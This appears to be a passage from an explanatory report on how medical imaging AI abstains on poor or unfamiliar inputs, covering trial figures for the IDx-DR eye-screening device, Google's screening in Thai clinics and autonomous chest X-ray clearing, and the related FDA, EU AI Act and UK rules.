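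#### Why far inputs flatter a detector

The choice of unfamiliar inputs for a test can make a detector look far better than it is. Suppose 2 of the clinic's 20 unfamiliar patients had a scan of the wrong body part, and the other 18 have rare diseases that resemble common ones. The detector catches both wrong scans and 4 of the rare diseases, for the same total of 6. A developer could report a detection rate of 100% by testing it only on scans of the wrong body part. The rate would be 22% on the rare diseases alone and 61% on equal numbers of each.

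A radiologist will usually notice a scan of the wrong body part even without a detector. But both the radiologist and the model can mistake a rare disease for a common one that looks similar, so a hospital should ask for the detection rate on such near inputs before it buys the software.

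## Abstention in authorised medical devices and in regulation

An autonomous device reports its result without a clinician reading the image first, so its maker must decide in advance which images the device will reject and what happens to the patients whose images are rejected. The longest-established example screens people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness.

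### How an eye-screening device refuses

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI system it had allowed in any field of medicine. Staff at a primary care clinic take two photographs of each eye. If the photographs are good enough, the software reports either that the patient has "more than mild" diabetic retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that the patient does not and should return in 12 months (Retinal Physician, *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*).

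*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes how the device abstains. A separate algorithm checks that the photographs show the right area of the retina and that their focus, colour balance and exposure are adequate. Within seconds, it indicates whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality, so the operator can retake the photographs while the patient is still there. If repeated attempts fail, the software recommends drops to widen the pupils.

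In the trial, about 35% of patients needed at least one repeat attempt and 24% needed the drops. Of the 852 patients whose eyes an expert reading centre had graded, 33 (3.9%) still got no result. The table shows what happened to all 852.

| Device's output | More than mild retinopathy | No or mild retinopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Refer to a specialist | 173 | 65 |
| Return in 12 months | 25 | 556 |
| Insufficient image quality | 10 | 23 |

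The published sensitivity of about 87% excludes the refused patients in the bottom row. If every refused patient saw a specialist, 183 of the 208 people with the disease (88%) would see one. If none did, 83% would. The disease was more common among refused patients (30%) than among the others (24%), so a refusal is not a sign that the eye is healthy.

The FDA's decision summary, reproduced on Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, instructs clinics to immediately retest a patient who gets no result, or refer them to an eye care provider. It also warns that a patient who gets no result even with widened pupils may have sight-threatening retinopathy or another problem, such as a cataract. In the trial, cloudy lenses made good photographs harder to get, so some patients who get no result are referred to a specialist they need anyway.

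### Refusals in Thai clinics

Refusals were a bigger problem when Google tried its own eye-screening system in Thailand, which had roughly 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020). They found a conflict between the image quality the model required and what clinics with limited resources could provide.

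According to Fudzilla, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any below a quality threshold, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* quotes Beede as saying that social and environmental factors affected nurses' workflows and patients' experience as well as the model's performance. When software rejects a photograph, the nurse has to take another or refer the patient, who may then have to make a second journey.

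The rejection rates in Thailand (a fifth of images) and the American trial (4% of patients) are not directly comparable. Many first attempts failed in the American trial too, but its operators had time to repeat them and could use drops to dilate the pupils. A busy clinic that cannot do the same will refuse more patients, even with an identical model.

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people and the software gives no result for 200 of them, 20 of whom have retinopathy. If it were made to give a result for everyone, it might correctly flag 14 of those 20 and wrongly flag 18 of the other 180. If 60% of referred patients attend, specialists would see 19 of the flagged people and diagnose about 8. If the clinic instead refers all 200, specialists would see 120 people and diagnose 12. Abstaining therefore finds about four more patients but requires about 100 more visits. But if only 40% of people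 attend after hearing that there was "no result", specialists would diagnose 8, about the same number as without abstention.

Better lighting and time for a second photograph may therefore help more than changing the model. Lowering the quality threshold would also reduce refusals, but some of the extra answers would be wrong.

A later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, included 7,651 patients. The system referred 31.5% of them for eye disease, ungradable images or poor vision. Retinal specialists checked every image as a safety measure. This protects patients from the system's confident errors but doesn't save specialists any time.

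### Clearing normal chest X-rays

Oxipit's ChestLink reports chest X-rays as normal when it is highly confident and leaves all others to a radiologist. It was the first autonomous X-ray product of this kind to receive a CE mark, which allows its sale in the European Union.

Plesner, Müller and colleagues, in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), tested the software on stored X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Specialists judged 429 to be normal, and the software cleared 120 of those. It also cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones, including one with a critical finding. In total it cleared 130 of the 1,529 X-rays, a coverage of 8.5%.

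The software wrongly cleared fewer than 1% of the abnormal X-rays, giving a reported sensitivity of 99.1%. But 10 of the 130 X-rays it cleared were abnormal, a selective risk of 7.7%. Some of these errors may have been harmless, since "abnormal" included minor findings. The radiologists' original reports had missed far more abnormal X-rays, including 39 of 597 critical cases, but the radiologists had to report every X-ray, including the difficult ones.

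The same product looked much safer in Finnish primary care. Oxipit's *ChestLink autonomous AI application clinical performance* reports a sensitivity of 99.8% on 9,579 stored X-rays and no missed critical findings. The table compares these results with those of two large studies of other systems, taken from a review by Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. The Finnish percentages for coverage and selective risk are estimates from the published figures.

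| Setting | Coverage | Selective risk | Abnormal X-rays wrongly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals, ChestLink | 8.5% | 7.7% | 0.9% |
| Finnish primary care, ChestLink | About 18% | About 0.6% | 0.2% |
| General population, Russia | 54.8% | 0.09% | 0.1% |
| General population, India | 99.8% | 0.1% | 33% |

The Indian system had a very low selective risk but missed a third of the abnormal X-rays. Only 0.3% of the million X-rays were abnormal, so a system that labelled them all normal would have had a selective risk of 0.3%. A buyer needs to know both the selective risk and the share of abnormal X-rays missed, measured on patients like its own.

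Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such systems are ready for clinical practice. However, the only large real-world study they found was the Russian one, which Vasilev also led. Its figures show no false alarms among 315,201 normal X-rays. Other hospitals should not assume they would get the same result.

A stricter threshold misses fewer important findings but leaves radiologists more X-rays to read. In a 2024 study by Plesner and colleagues, reported in AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*, an AI tool could clear 24.5% of unremarkable X-rays while missing 0.1% of those with important findings. The share it could clear rose to 47.1% when it was allowed to miss 1%, but only to 52.7% when it was allowed to miss 2%.

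The type of error matters too. HCPLive's *AI tool can rule out unremarkable pathology on chest x-ray* reports critical misses in 2.2% of cases for the AI and 1.1% for radiologists in the same study. Plesner attributes the difference to radiologists taking the patient's circumstances into account, which the AI does not do. A device that reports normal results by itself would therefore need a higher sensitivity than a radiologist to be equally safe.

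Once radiologists stop reading the cleared X-rays, a hospital also loses its usual way of finding mistakes. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) suggest having radiologists read a random sample. This is sensible, but the sample has to be large. If one cleared X-ray in 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 500 will usually contain no errors.

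Autonomous reporting is spreading. In *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, Blake (2026) says that a September 2026 certification allows software from the company Vara to report normal breast screening exams in 32 European countries without direct review by a radiologist.

### A good photograph of an unfamiliar disease

An image-quality check would accept a sharp photograph of a disease absent from the model's training data, even though it would reject a blurred photograph of ordinary retinopathy. Catching the unfamiliar disease would require a test for unfamiliar inputs that assesses what the image shows.

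IDx-DR has a quality check but no described test for unfamiliar disease. AEYE-DS, a similar device that the FDA cleared in 2022, has no output for unfamiliar disease either. Innolitics lists its outputs as retinopathy detected, not detected or insufficient quality. LumineticsGo, a newer device with a handheld camera, uses essentially the same quality check as IDx-DR, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. The refusals in Thailand also concerned image quality.

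The IDx-DR trial gives some idea of what a quality check lets through. The device returned a negative result for 6 of the 11 patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and for 13 of the 26 with deposits or pigment loss in the retina that can indicate macular degeneration. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six would have some form of glaucoma.

These negatives could be correct, because the device tests only for more than mild diabetic retinopathy. The FDA warns in its summary that patients should not rely on it to detect any other disease. But a patient told to come back in 12 months could easily conclude that their eyes are healthy. The safeguard is a clinician who explains the test's limits and makes sure the patient still has regular eye examinations.

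Staff are partly responsible for excluding even plainly unrelated images. The same summary includes an instruction not to submit photographs of other tissues or objects, although the device's check of the retinal area may stop many of these images.

ChestLink relies on a confidence threshold, which is neither a quality check nor a test for unfamiliar disease. Its default gives some protection, because any X-ray that the software does not confidently classify as normal goes to a radiologist, even if the software cannot identify the disease. It could still miss an unfamiliar disease whose signs are so faint, or so unlike those in the training data, that it classifies the X-ray as normal.

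The review contains little evidence on that danger. One of its 11 studies tested a model on tuberculosis and COVID-19, two diseases absent from its training data, but Vasilev and colleagues left those tests out because each covered only one disease.

### What US rules require

The FDA set binding requirements, called special controls, for retinal diagnostic software when it authorised IDx-DR. Innolitics reproduces them in full. Manufacturers must test clinical performance under the expected conditions of use, analyse hazards and document how they manage component failures that could lead to incorrect reports. They must also train users to take good photographs, and the label must warn against using the device to screen for other diseases.

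These controls do not require the software to abstain or to detect an unfamiliar disease, nor do they explicitly require it to refuse poor images. The FDA reviewed the quality check as part of the product, so the company might need a new review to remove it, but another manufacturer could try to meet the controls in a different way.

In January 2025, the FDA also issued more general draft guidance for AI-enabled devices. The 67-page draft covers a product's whole life, including its data, risks and user interface (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). In early 2026, the FDA still had the final version on its "B-List" of planned guidance.

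Finalising the draft would not by itself require devices to abstain. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the agency as saying that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". A reviewer can still ask how a device handles unusual images, and a company that wants authorisation has good reason to answer well.

The FDA has already finalised its guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which covers plans in which a manufacturer describes future changes to its AI and how it will assess them. A manufacturer could perhaps use such a plan to adjust an abstention threshold after seeing how many patients a device abstains on in real clinics, but the plan does not oblige anyone to add a threshold.

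### What European law will require

The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring a fail-safe design. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in their surroundings. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. The Act's introductory text gives the example of a system that safely interrupts its operation outside predetermined boundaries. This could describe a model that abstains on an unfamiliar scan, but the introductory text only explains the law and does not create a duty.

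Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people in charge of a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. These powers help only if someone notices a problem, and a confident "normal" result for a disease unfamiliar to the system gives the overseer no reason to suspect one.

Neither article explicitly requires abstention or detection of unfamiliar inputs. A regulator could reasonably ask for both under the general duty of resilience, but a manufacturer could argue that extensive testing, clear instructions and human review are enough.

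These requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by listed EU safety laws. The second group includes medical devices that need outside assessment before sale.

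The duties could also become narrower before then. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* describes a mechanism for limiting AI Act requirements that overlap with other product laws, including those on medical devices. Systems already on the market have a grace period, so they may not have to meet the new requirements immediately.

The United Kingdom has a stricter rule. Nash and colleagues explain that its radiation regulations require a human to sign off every X-ray report, which currently makes autonomous reporting illegal there. The rule keeps a person responsible for each result but does not require the software to flag images unlike any in its training data.
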